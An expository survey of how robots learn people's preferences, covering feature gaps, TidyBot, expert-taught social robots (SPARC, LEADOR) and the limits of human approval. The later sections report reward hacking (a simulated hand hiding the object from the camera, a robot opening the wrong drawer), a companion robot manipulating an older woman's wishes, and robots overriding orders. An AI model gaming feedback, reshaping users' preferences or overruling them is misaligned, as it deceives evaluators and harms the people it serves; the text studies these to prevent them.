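A robot that infers what people want can explain their behaviour only with the features it has, which is the main weakness of this approach. The owner might keep choosing the slow path for the soup because the fast one passes a room where a baby is asleep. A robot whose features are speed, distance from people and spill risk cannot represent that reason. It will count each choice as evidence that the owner is careful, and after five choices it will be 99.7 per cent certain of this. It will then carry everything slowly, even when the baby is out, and will take a slow path even if that path passes the baby's room.

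More data make this worse, because the robot becomes more confident in the wrong explanation. (Whether a robot should act on wishes it has inferred is a further problem, even when it infers them correctly.)

Andreea Bobu and colleagues have proposed two remedies. In the first, the robot checks how well the features it knows can explain a correction, and it learns less from the correction if none of them explains it well. This helps when neither speed nor spills can explain a push. It would not help with the soup, because a careful owner would also choose the slow path all five times.

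The second remedy is to teach the robot the missing feature. The person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to beside it. From a few of these movements, a neural network learns to compute a number that decreases along each movement, and the robot adds this number to its features. But the person must first realise that the robot lacks the feature, and its behaviour may not reveal this until it causes a problem, such as waking a baby.

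Correcting a robot by moving its arm can also be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging an arm away from a laptop also takes it further from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. The person could have wanted any of these. And no movement of the arm can express a wish about two objects, such as keeping the cup away from the laptop. They suggest moving the objects instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the person, wearing a headset that shows a virtual scene, moves the objects until the movement is acceptable. Since only the objects have changed, their positions must be why the movement became acceptable.

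In one test by Ngui and colleagues, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models they tried learned which object to avoid from examples of arm movements, and all of them learned to avoid the whole area. When the examples instead showed the laptop being moved away, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid. That model relied on properties such as "open", "fragile" and "hot", which the researchers had entered for each object, so somebody still had to think of the relevant features. The researchers also made all the examples themselves, and they plan to study whether owners would think of rearranging a table to teach a robot.

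### Household rules in words

Where people keep an object at home can depend on almost any of its properties, including its colour, its material and the season they use it in. No engineer could list all of these as features. Large language models have learned about many of them from text, so researchers have used these models to work out people's tidying rules.

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, built a mobile robot that learns from a few typed examples where a person wants things put away. The user might type, for instance, that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. A language model turns these examples into a general rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot drives to the nearest object on the floor and takes a picture, and an image classifier decides which category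 in the rule fits best. The language model then picks the place, and the robot puts the object there. The robot can learn in the same way which objects it may toss instead of setting down.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules on 96 written scenarios, each with four to ten examples and the same number of new objects to put away.

| How the system decided where new objects go | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model without any examples from the user | 45.6% |
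| Language model with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example | 83.7% |
| Language model that first sums up the examples | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The first row shows that common sense helps little here, because sensible people disagree about where socks go. The gap between the second and fourth rows shows that putting the rule into words matters in itself. Another advantage of a summary over a list of weights is that the owner can read and correct it.

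The physical robot put away 85 per cent of 240 objects correctly. It failed on some because the overhead cameras didn't find them, the classifier put them in the wrong category or the arm fumbled them. When given the right category, the language model always chose the right place. The room was easier than most homes, though. The researchers had given the robot the position of every container, and it could not drive over clutter.

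Forty people also compared TidyBot's choices with those of the system that copied the most similar example. They preferred TidyBot's choices 46.9 per cent of the time and the other system's 19.1 per cent, and otherwise had no preference. But they all came from the researchers' own institutions, and they judged how well each system followed written preferences, without living with a robot that had learned their own.

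Language does not remove the problem of missing features. Perhaps the yellow shirt and the white socks go in the drawer because they belong to a child, and the dark shirts hang in the closet because they belong to a parent. The rule about colours fits all four examples, but the robot will put the parent's white shirt in the child's drawer. A camera cannot see who owns a shirt. The owner could add this in words, but only after noticing the mistake. (And the child may have a different view of where the socks belong.)

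More recently, Collin and Ayub (2026) questioned TidyBot's assumption that everything on the floor should go somewhere else. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, they point out that a mug on the worktop may be clutter to one person and in its proper place to another. Their system can leave an object where it is. It trains a small model for each user and room from a few examples of how that person arranges things, and consults a language model only when the small model's prediction is uncertain. This costs less and sends less information about the home to outside companies.

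Collin and Ayub report that the system did better than earlier ones that rely on language models throughout, which they call initial evidence. The test was rather artificial, because a language model generated the 30 users and their 900 room arrangements by playing characters, such as one who keeps everything on display and one who puts out very little. The researchers warn that the arrangements are not validated human preferences.

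Few tests involve real households. TidyBot's 96 scenarios focus almost entirely on user preferences, but they consist only of text. *RoboTidy* (2025), which offers 500 realistic virtual homes for testing robots, goes too far in claiming that current tidying benchmarks do not model user preferences at all.

Other systems are meant to spare the user from typing examples. *PARAssist* (2026) describes several of them. One watched people do their part of a shared job, such as making pizza, and worked out the order they preferred. Another asked questions to find out how widely a preference applied. A third used a language model to describe chores by concepts such as "fragile objects", then predicted how to handle a new chore from the user's earlier feedback on what to delegate to the robot. Such a system could learn that its owner wants to wash the crystal glasses personally, which a rule about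 drawers and closets could not express.

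## Teaching social behaviour on the job

Trial and error is a poor way for a robot to learn social behaviour because people have to put up with its mistakes. If a robot tutor congratulates a child who has just got something wrong, the child may stop trusting it. That is harder to undo than a tidying robot's mistake of putting a shirt in the wrong drawer, since the owner can simply move the shirt. Trial and error also needs many attempts, and each one takes up somebody's time. Simulation is little help, because no simulator reproduces children's behaviour closely enough for a robot to practise on.

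The people who know what a social robot should do rarely program it. A good teacher can tell when a child needs a hint and when to say nothing, but would struggle to write this down as rules for an engineer. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues had an expert teach a robot while it worked with children. They set three conditions for this kind of learning: the robot must behave acceptably from the start, learn from few examples, and be teachable by someone with little technical knowledge.

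### Suggestions with a veto

Their method is called SPARC, short for Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies. It works like this:

1. At first, the robot does nothing by itself. The teacher picks every action on a tablet, and the robot carries it out.
2. The software stores each choice together with the situation in which the teacher made it, and soon starts suggesting actions on the tablet.
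3. The teacher can confirm a suggestion, cancel it or pick a different action.
4. If the teacher does none of these, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay.
5. The software learns from the teacher's responses. Once the teacher trusts the suggestions, the robot can work alone, with a program accepting all of them.

The delay puts SPARC at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the person has a limited time to veto an action. The teacher can stop a bad remark before the child hears it, whereas a person who takes over control of a robot usually does so after it has started to go wrong. SPARC is meant to give the teacher less and less to do over time, much as someone typing on a phone can accept more suggested words once the phone predicts them well.

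To choose a suggestion, the software searches its memory for similar situations. Actions the teacher picked or confirmed have a reward of 1, and those the teacher refused have a reward of −1. When picking an action, the teacher also marks which parts of the scene it depends on, such as the mouse and the wheat. The software ignores the rest, which lets it learn from few examples even when hundreds of numbers describe each situation.

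Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert for Real World Socially Assistive Robot*, adapted the algorithm for a gym and give a formula for similarity:

similarity = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i in the stored situation, x′ᵢ is its value now, and n is the number of features. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1. For every action, the software finds the most similar stored example and multiplies the similarity by that example's reward. It suggests the action with the highest result, if that result exceeds a threshold.

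Suppose the only feature is how recently a child fed an animal in a game, which is 1 at the moment of feeding and fades towards 0. Its value is now 0.4. The closest example of congratulating the child was at 0.5, and the teacher refused it, so congratulation scores 0.99 × −1 = −0.99. The closest example of encouragement was at 0.2, and the teacher confirmed it, so encouragement scores 0.96 × 1 = 0.96. The robot therefore suggests encouragement. A single refusal rules out congratulations at about that moment until the teacher approves one in a situation that matches better.

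### A robot tutor at school

Senft and colleagues tested SPARC in two primary schools in Plymouth with 75 children aged 8 to 10. Each child sat at a large touchscreen opposite a NAO, a small humanoid robot, and played a game about food webs. Ten animals gradually lost energy, and the child kept them alive by dragging them to something they eat. A round ended when three animals ran out of energy. Each child played four rounds and took a knowledge test before, halfway through and afterwards.

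The robot could choose from 655 actions. It could move an animal closer to its food as a hint, point something out, remind the child of the rules, encourage or congratulate. The software described each situation with 210 numbers, such as the animals' energy, the distances between them and the time since the child last touched the screen.

The researchers divided the children into three groups of 25. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions at the start and no help during the game. In the supervised group, a teacher used SPARC to control and train the robot. In the autonomous group, the robot used what it had learned from the teacher, and nobody could veto its actions. The teacher was a psychology PhD student, later a co-author, who did not know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers expected to find. She practised with two children, the researchers reset the software, and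 she then taught the robot for a little over three hours in total.

When it acted by itself, the robot timed its actions much as she had. *LEADOR*, a later paper by Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan that draws on this study, gives the example of congratulations, which normally came about two seconds after a child fed an animal. The robot also kept to the kinds of action she had used. Like her, for instance, it never moved an animal all the way to its food. But it used most kinds of action at different rates than she had. *LEADOR* describes the frequencies as similar, which doesn't match the original analysis.

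Children discovered more of the 25 correct food links when the robot helped them. Senft and colleagues compared the groups using Bayes factors, which indicate how many times better the data fit a difference between two groups than no difference. Compared with the passive group, the factor was 512 for the supervised group and 246 for the autonomous group. Between the supervised and autonomous groups it was 0.15, so the data favoured no difference. Children in the supervised group also kept their animals alive longer than those in the passive group, while the autonomous group showed only a trend in the same direction.

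But these children did not learn more. On average, children gained 12 per cent of the knowledge they had been missing with the passive robot, 11 per cent with the supervised one and 14 per cent with the autonomous one, and the data favoured there being no difference between the groups. This may be because the robot did some of the discovering. In one session, it moved the mouse next to the wheat, and the child, after trying a few other animals, fed the wheat to the mouse. That counts as a new link, but the child had less to work out than one who found it unaided.

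The study therefore shows that a person with no knowledge of the algorithm can pass on some of her timing and judgement in an afternoon's worth of teaching. It gives much weaker evidence that her judgement was valuable. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the taught robot only with one that offered no help, so a policy written by an engineer, or even a random one, might have done as well.

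### Why the teacher's work did not shrink

The numbers of suggestions the teacher accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant from the first child to the 25th. Senft and colleagues had expected her to accept more suggestions and start fewer actions herself as the robot improved. In the first minute with the 23rd child, the robot made eight suggestions and she confirmed two.

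Yet she said her work had become easier, and the researchers saw her typing notes on a laptop while keeping an eye on the tablet. Her diary helps to explain this. With the first three children, she paid little attention to the suggestions and focused on getting the robot to do the right thing. During the third session, she wrote that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions" and dismissing more of them than she wanted to. Between the fourth and eleventh sessions, she paid more attention to the suggestions but found the robot "a bit overwhelming", and sometimes held it back to slow the game down. From the twelfth session on, she let it do more. Even then, she noticed herself skipping good suggestions automatically, and by the end she still tended to block valid ones.

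Working the tablet became easier. The suggestions came so often that she didn't always have time to judge them, and cancelling was the safe choice, since a needless cancellation does a child very little harm and an inappropriate remark may do more. Anyone responsible for children would probably do the same. But these cancellations can mislead the robot, because a refusal has a reward of −1 whether the suggestion was wrong or merely came at a busy moment.

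Senft and colleagues suggest letting teachers control the learning as well as the robot, for instance by adjusting the algorithm's settings. A control for how often suggestions appear would have suited this teacher. They also want to repeat the study with other teachers, since one person's habits may explain much of what they found.

She adapted her teaching as well. According to the *LEADOR* paper, she noticed that many children didn't know what a dragonfly eats and gave them more hints about it. Towards the end she also saw that the robot seldom suggested certain actions, so she used those more often to make sure it would learn them. Someone who only recorded demonstrations for later training would not have seen which actions the robot was neglecting.

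### Involving the expert from the start

The researchers designed the school robot themselves, drawing on their experience with educational robots, and brought in the teacher only when the robot was ready to learn. LEADOR (Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots) is a method for involving the expert from the beginning. It combines participatory design with teaching on the job.

In ordinary participatory design, experts help decide what a robot should do, and engineers then program it. Winkle and colleagues object that experts' social skills tend to get lost during programming. In an earlier study, therapists adjusted to each patient so intuitively that the researchers could extract hardly any clear rules from what they said. Under LEADOR, engineers build a robot that can be taught, and the expert teaches it how to behave.

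| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | Researchers observe the place where the robot will work and talk to the people there |
| Interaction design | Expert and researchers choose a robot, plan what it will do with people, and settle whether the expert will stay involved |
| System specification | They decide which actions the robot can take, what it needs to sense, and how the teaching screen should work |
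| Technical implementation | Engineers build all of this, and expert and engineers try it out |
| Deployment | The expert teaches the robot while it works with real users, and can resume teaching at any time |

An expert could also use the method without SPARC or any machine learning, by writing and revising simple rules, as long as they do this on the spot and can see what the robot is about to do. Winkle and colleagues admit that the method may take more engineering work than an ordinary program, because someone also has to build the teaching tools.

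### A fitness instructor teaches a coach

LEADOR grew partly out of the gym study by Winkle and colleagues. A Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, coached people on a treadmill through Couch to 5km, a running programme from Britain's National Health Service. Its 27 sessions over nine weeks build up from short runs separated by walks to 30 minutes of running. The programme sets when to run and when to walk, so the robot mainly had to learn how to keep people motivated.

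A fitness instructor called Don spent 12.5 hours over six sessions designing the robot with the researchers. He put one of them through a mock workout while choosing the robot's actions on a draft of the tablet screen and explaining his choices aloud. He also wrote most of what the robot would say. It could praise the runner, tell a joke, ask how they felt, mention the time left, or tell them to speed up or slow down. Its style could be positive, challenging or sympathetic. The robot's inputs included the runner's heart rate, speed, progress through the session and scores on a personality test. The researchers dropped two facial measurements because treadmill vibration blurred the camera image.

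Ten people aged 26 to 60 took part, and one dropped out. The *LEADOR* paper counts 232 exercise sessions. Don taught the robot in 151 of them, it ran by itself in 32 (the original paper counts 28), and in the other 49 it followed rules Don had helped to write. The rules were for comparison, as the next best way of putting his expertise into a robot. He stood by in the autonomous sessions, but the runners weren't told he had stopped choosing the robot's actions.

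When it ran by itself, the taught robot used its actions in proportions very similar to Don's. Don had singled out two runners who needed different kinds of support, and the robot's choices for these two differed by more than chance would explain, while the rules produced almost identical behaviour for both.

Don taught the robot what to do and for whom, but it did not learn when to act. It generated a suggestion every time the software updated its picture of the situation, twice a second, so the researchers set the pace. They limited it to one suggestion every 10 seconds to avoid swamping Don, then lengthened the interval to 30 seconds for the autonomous sessions to match the rules.

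Winkle and colleagues blame the robot's excessive suggestions on the simple learning algorithm and the lack of any way to represent doing nothing as a good choice. Under the similarity formula, a situation that differs from a stored one by 0.5 on every feature still has a similarity of 0.75, so the robot nearly always finds some approved action that seems to fit. When Don stayed silent because a runner needed to concentrate, the robot stored no example. Cancelling a suggestion teaches the robot that a particular action was wrong, not that silence was right. The teacher at the school had a similar problem with a robot that made too many suggestions.

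Winkle and colleagues conclude that teaching produced more appropriate behaviour than the rules, but the two robots differed in more than how they had acquired their behaviour. The robot with rules had fewer actions, because Don could not say in general when a joke would be welcome and thought that a badly timed "speed up" might be dangerous. Both cases illustrate what is hard to put into rules. Participants said the taught robot had become more helpful and better at telling them to slow down when tired, but in most of their sessions with it, Don was still choosing or approving its actions, so some of the credit is his. The researchers call these results preliminary.

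The study is better evidence of how an expert's job can change when they work with a robot. Don asked for a cool-down at the end of each session, so the engineers added an instruction to walk, and he taught the robot how to support it. As the runs got longer, he began stretching with one runner while the robot warmed up the next. He saw the robot more as a colleague than a tool, and said its suggestions could be right even when he would have said something else. One runner was happy to follow the robot's instructions because Don was there in case anything went wrong.

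In both studies, the expert was still rejecting many of the robot's suggestions at the end of training, but judged its behaviour acceptable once it ran alone. Winkle and colleagues wonder whether having suggestions to reject makes an expert pickier, or whether the suggestions influence what the expert does. Nobody tested this by having the same expert control a robot that made no suggestions. Neither project involved the children or runners in designing the robot, which the *LEADOR* paper names as a key limitation. It also proposes cases where the teacher and user could be the same person, such as an older person teaching a robot carer at home.

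### Learning from recorded conversations

If experts already do the job every day, a robot could learn by watching them, without anyone sitting beside it with a tablet. Liu (2017), in *Data-Driven HRI*, tried this with a robot shopkeeper. In a laboratory fitted out as a camera shop, four people took turns as the shopkeeper and ten others played customers. Some customers were looking for a camera with a particular feature, such as a large memory, and others were just browsing. Over 178 conversations, ceiling sensors tracked where both shopkeepers and customers walked, and phones recorded what they said.

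People phrase the same question in different ways, so the software first reduced the recordings to typical behaviour. It grouped similar shopkeeper sentences and picked a representative from each group, and it did the same for the places where people stopped and the routes they walked. It also recognised standard positions, such as shopkeeper and customer standing together at a camera. A classifier then learned which of the shopkeeper's typical actions usually followed what the customer had just said and done.

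Seventeen people visited the resulting robot shopkeeper, Robovie. It greeted them, led them to cameras and answered questions about price or battery life. Robohub's *Robot's Delight* (2017), written by one of Liu's collaborators, reports that it behaved correctly 84.8 per cent of the time, although the speech recognition was only 76.8 per cent accurate. It could respond correctly to misheard sentences because the training data contained the same mishearings. The recogniser often heard "camera" as "scammer", for example, and the robot had in effect learned to treat these as the same word. The researchers later taught an android to imitate a travel agent, and added a way to track the topic so that the android could answer questions such as how much "this package" costs.

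Liu looked into the 201 mistakes among the shopkeeper's 1,281 actions. These were the most common causes:

| Cause | Mistakes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no similar cases in the recordings | 54 | A customer asks how one camera compares with another |
| Misheard speech | 44 | "Colours" becomes "calories" |
| No memory of the earlier conversation | 23 | The robot keeps offering help to someone who wants to be left alone |
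| Wrong guess about where the customer is going | 17 | The robot thanks a customer for coming who isn't leaving |

More recordings should help with the first cause. A few mistakes happened because customers treated the robot differently from a human shopkeeper, and more recordings of human shopkeepers would not prevent those. Customers called a human shopkeeper over with an "excuse me", but often asked the robot their question from across the room, which nobody had done in the recordings.

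The robot also had no examples of how to correct its own mistakes. Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda, in *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning*, re-examined customers' visits to this robot and to a simpler version of it. Sometimes the robot answered a question while standing at the wrong camera, and the customer couldn't tell which one it meant. When a customer said "thank you" for an answer, the robot sometimes took this as a farewell and said goodbye, and some customers left with questions unanswered. Human shopkeepers don't make these mistakes, so the recordings never show how to recover from them. A cloned policy for a robot arm has the same problem when the arm drifts into a position that no demonstration covered. Ravishankar and colleagues suggest using customers' reactions to detect errors. Kyoto University's *Dataset*, published with their 2024 follow-up, labels each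 turn in the conversations with any error and how the customer responded.

Behaviour learned from recordings also tends to reflect the most frequent patterns, with no adjustment for individuals, as Doering, Liu and colleagues note in *Curiosity did not kill the robot*. Their robot shopkeeper therefore learned from recordings first and then from its own interactions. That order makes sense for a school or gym as well. Recordings could give the robot a reasonable start, and a teacher's veto could protect people from mistakes caused by gaps in the recordings. The teacher would spend fewer hours steering the robot from scratch but would still have to watch it.

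### When a language model supplies the words

The robots in the school, the gym and the camera shop came before large language models, and could only say sentences that people had written for them or spoken in a recording. With a language model and the cameras' feature sheets, Robovie could probably have compared two cameras or repeated an answer. An expert could also teach such a robot in words. For example, Don might have told it that one runner likes a challenge and another needs sympathy, so that it didn't have to learn this from 151 sessions of examples.

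Vetoing the model's remarks would be harder, though. The teacher at the school knew what each button would make the robot do, so she could judge a suggestion such as "encouragement" at a glance, and she still felt overwhelmed. She would have had to read a newly written sentence in full before the delay ran out. A therapist could have the model choose only from phrases they had approved, but it would lose much of its flexibility. They could instead read the conversations afterwards and correct the instructions, but the patient would already have heard any mistakes the first version produced.

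Better wording would not settle when to speak, either. A language model normally replies when someone has said something to it, but Don's robot had to decide whether to address a runner who was out of breath and silent. Even well-phrased remarks could become tiresome if they came every half-minute during a 30-minute run.

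## When the teacher's approval is a poor guide

Every teaching method described so far treats what the teacher does, says or approves of as evidence of how the robot should behave. Careless demonstrations weaken that evidence, and people who share a robot may disagree. The evidence can also mislead when a single teacher means well and pays attention. Edith, a hypothetical owner, is 81 and lives alone. She teaches her home robot conscientiously, praising what she likes and correcting what she doesn't.

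### Behaviour that only looks right

Edith can judge only what she sees. If she praises the robot whenever the living room looks tidy, it may learn to push her things under the sofa. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning that surprised its developers, gives a similar example of a robot that hides clutter in the wrong cabinets.

In the best-known actual case, Christiano and colleagues (*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017) had people compare short video clips of a simulated robot's behaviour. A network learned to predict their choices, and the robot then practised to raise the score the network gave it. According to Dharna and colleagues, when the task was to grasp an object, the robot put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching. The researchers fixed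 this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

This can happen without the robot intending to deceive. Suppose it grasps the object in only one attempt out of ten, but can hold its hand in front of the object every time. If the evaluators approve of both equally, grasping earns an average of 0.1 points per attempt and hovering earns 1, so trial and error favours hovering. The evaluators also work fast. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 judgements take about five hours, or 3.6 seconds each.

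Many researchers now replace the human evaluator with a ready-made network that scores a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack* (a different team from the one that built HIL-SERL), tested one such network, Robometer. They used its scores to train a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They then ran the resulting policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row below.

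| How the researchers scored the practice | Opened the middle drawer | Opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of whether the middle drawer opened | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with the other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

With Robometer, the robot got better at the task but also became nearly three times as likely to open the wrong drawer. The success rate alone would not have revealed this problem, and Robometer's overall accuracy would not have helped much either. Given a successful and a failed attempt from the simulation, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, little better than chance. Most failures achieve nothing and are easy to recognise, so they raise the overall figure.

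The success rate and the error rate can rise together because of how practice changes behaviour. When training also keeps the robot close to what it did before, the ideal result is

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where the share is how often an outcome occurs and β sets how strongly the robot sticks to its old behaviour. Say that a robot opens the right drawer in 20 per cent of attempts, the wrong one in 15 per cent and neither in 65 per cent, and that these outcomes score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. With β at 0.5, the new shares are about 41, 25 and 33 per cent. The wrong drawer gains although the right one scores higher, because both replace attempts that achieved nothing.

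This suggests checking, before training, for failures that score higher than the attempts they could replace. In a second task, stacking a cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements of the objects. Practice then raised the share of wrong cubes from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement, but did not raise it in the other two. Luo and colleagues also found a fix, shown in the last row of the table. They scored each attempt on images that showed everything the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, so an attempt that had opened the upper drawer seemed to have opened nothing.

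Edith would notice an open upper drawer if she were standing in front of it, but she might miss it if she were rating a short clip on her phone. She might also miss a mistake that is harder to see, such as a dirty plate put back in the cupboard. Her best protection is to check the result by opening the cupboard before she says "good". A second camera angle would give similar protection to someone rating clips. Neither is a complete solution, and Dharna and colleagues advise developers to keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

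### What she wants now and what is good for her

Edith's knees hurt, and her physiotherapist has told her to keep walking. She says "good" whenever the robot brings her something and "no" when it suggests she come to the kitchen with it. The robot learns to fetch everything, and a few months later she can no longer manage the stairs.

Edith wanted the tea and the robot brought it, so she was not misled by appearances. TAMER relies on the teacher to consider later consequences, but Edith had no reason to do so on any particular day, because one more cup of tea in her chair does no harm.

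Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that designers should not equate satisfying people's preferences with doing them good. Several of their arguments apply to Edith.

A preference usually applies to a narrow question. If she compares two ways of bringing the tea, her choice shows which delivery is better, but not whether it would be better for her to get the tea herself. Her preferences also come from deeper values, such as comfort and independence, and one "good" doesn't reveal how she weighs them. Using a reward function that adds up weighted features means assuming that she would trade one value for the other at a fixed rate, which may not be true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are used to balancing quality against cost.

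Preferences also adapt to circumstances. After months in her chair, Edith may stop wanting to go upstairs. A robot that satisfied all her remaining wishes would score perfectly, but that score would be poor evidence that she is doing well.

The robot could instead act on what she would want if she were better informed and had thought about it. This helps if she doesn't know that sitting weakens her legs. If she does know, the robot has to guess how further reflection would change her mind, and she cannot easily correct that guess because she hasn't done the reflecting.

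Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standard of a good assistant instead. A good assistant is unsure what the person wants, understands the values behind a request, helps with hard choices without making them for the person, and respects other people. The proposal is a direction for research, not a working method, so society would have to settle the details.

The obvious worry is paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests, which could justify a robot that refuses to fetch the tea. They also say that the assistant should respect autonomy and not try to optimise anyone's life, which counts against refusing. Edith may know that walking is good for her and prefer to save her energy for her grandchildren's visit. Her knee may be inflamed today in a way no camera can detect. The member of the guide-robot team who disliked being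 steered to the lift is unlikely to prefer a robot that insists on the stairs.

Refusing someone a cup of tea she has asked for seems worse than making her a little too comfortable, so the robot should be able to suggest but not refuse. Edith and her physiotherapist could set a rule, for instance that in the mornings the robot offers to walk to the kitchen with her before it fetches anything. She could still say no each time, but the robot would be guided by what she wants on reflection as well as by her approval in the moment.

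A rule that a person sets for her assistant becomes harder to apply when she later wants to drop it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must then override either her earlier wish or her present one.

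### A robot that changes what people want

Alice's case is worse if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant that learns to maximise her satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health instead of nagging her about vegetables, because soothing satisfies her more. She would then be content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

A companion robot could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose that Edith plays cards at a club on Thursdays, and that the robot can either leave her to it or coax her to stay in and talk. At first she dislikes the coaxing, which scores −10. But an afternoon at home makes her a little less keen on going out, and from then on she enjoys being coaxed, which scores 10. If the robot leaves her alone, the score is 0 and her old taste for company returns. Three weeks of coaxing therefore earn

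−10 + 10 + 10 = 10

so a robot that plans at least three weeks ahead will keep her at home. These numbers simplify an example in which Carroll and colleagues have a system turn a man into a conspiracy theorist.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind θ, which covers their wants, beliefs and mood. The total in the example above is then

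R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + R(θ₃, a₃)

where a is what the robot does each week, and each week's Edith judges that week. A designer could choose a different judge. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possibilities and found a flaw in every one.

| Who judges the robot's behaviour | What happens to Edith | The flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Edith as she is each week | The robot coaxes her | Changing her pays off |
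| Edith as she is at the end | It coaxes her, even if it plans only one week ahead | Her earlier wishes count for nothing |
| Edith as she was at the start | It leaves her alone | If she was lonely and withdrawn when training began, the robot tries to keep her that way |
| Edith as she would have become without the robot | It leaves her alone | It gives up on helping her to change for the better |
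| Edith each week, with a ban on changing her at all | It leaves her alone | It may hardly be able to do anything |
| Edith this week, with no thought for later | It leaves her alone | It may use flattery that pleases her now and grates later |
| One version of Edith that somebody has picked | It depends on the choice | Somebody has to pick |
| Every possible Edith, who must all find the robot at least as good as no robot | It leaves her alone | They may never agree on anything |

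Existing ways of teaching robots already involve such a choice, usually implicitly. If a robot asks someone which of the last two months was better, the person answering has already been shaped by those months, as in the second row. Carroll and colleagues place TAMER in the first row, citing a 2013 paper on it. The original version, which considers only approval of the next action, seems closer to the sixth.

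Forbidding robots to influence people would also rule out good influence. Friends change what people want all the time, and a tutor or therapist who changed nothing would be useless. Good and bad influence can produce the same numbers. The same −10 followed by 10 could describe a robot that coaxes a housebound woman to a card club that she dreads at first and then loves. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, too, a different story behind the same numbers can turn manipulation into welcome help.

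Some evidence suggests that a robot can steer people by how it acts. In a user study in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), people balanced a pendulum together with a robot. One version of the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum, which led participants to think that the robot had a different goal, and they became more involved in the task. The study does not show that a robot can change what people enjoy, which would take a much longer experiment.

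Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will solve the problem, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. A companion robot that learned from minutes of conversation, much as recommendation systems often learn from clicks, would have a reason to keep Edith away from her club. Its maker could at least avoid this most obvious incentive. Edith could also say in advance which influences she would welcome, such as encouragement to go out, and the robot could remind her of this later so that she would know if she had changed her mind.

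### When the robot thinks it knows better

A robot that has worked out what Edith wants may conclude that her latest order is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when the robot should follow the order anyway. In their model, the person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot is designed to pursue the same outcome, but it has to infer what the person wants from their orders. It does this using much the same theory of imperfect choice as robots that learn from comparisons.

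Some made-up numbers show the trade-off. Say that Edith's orders are right 70 per cent of the time and the robot's inferences 85 per cent of the time. A hundred orders might divide like this:

| | The robot's inference is right | The robot's inference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edith's order is right | 66 | 4 |
| Edith's order is wrong | 19 | 11 |

An obedient robot does the right thing 70 times, while one that acts on its inferences does so 85 times. If the second robot makes the same mistake as Edith in the 11 cases where both are wrong (bottom right), it disobeys her 23 times, 19 of them for the better and 4 for the worse.

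Milli and colleagues proved more generally that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it obeys every order only if the person never errs. In their example, a self-driving car should ignore a child who accidentally switches it to manual, but give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow.

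The advantage can reverse when the robot's model leaves out something that matters. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 cases, the right action depends on whether Edith's visiting great-grandson is asleep, which the robot's features do not cover. The robot is still right in 85 per cent of the other 60 cases, or 51, but it is right in only a quarter of the 40, or 10. It is therefore right 61 times, compared with 70 if it simply obeyed Edith, and it now overrules her when she knows something it doesn't.

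In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than the always-obedient ones. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features if in doubt. They also favour a simple method of inferring a person's wishes, which is to pick the weights that make the orders so far most likely. Of all the robots that act on inferred wishes, one using this method is the most likely to obey a person's first order.

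That inclination provides a test for missing features. Suppose a robot knows only how fast and how smooth each route through the house is, and that of three routes, one is best on both, one is worst on both and one is in between. No weights on speed and smoothness make the middle route the single best choice. If Edith orders the robot to take it, either she has made a mistake or the model is missing something. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action if it had inferred her wishes from that order alone. If it often would not have, it keeps obeying her after the trial. With a trial period of ten orders, this helped the robots that were missing features and did not harm the others.

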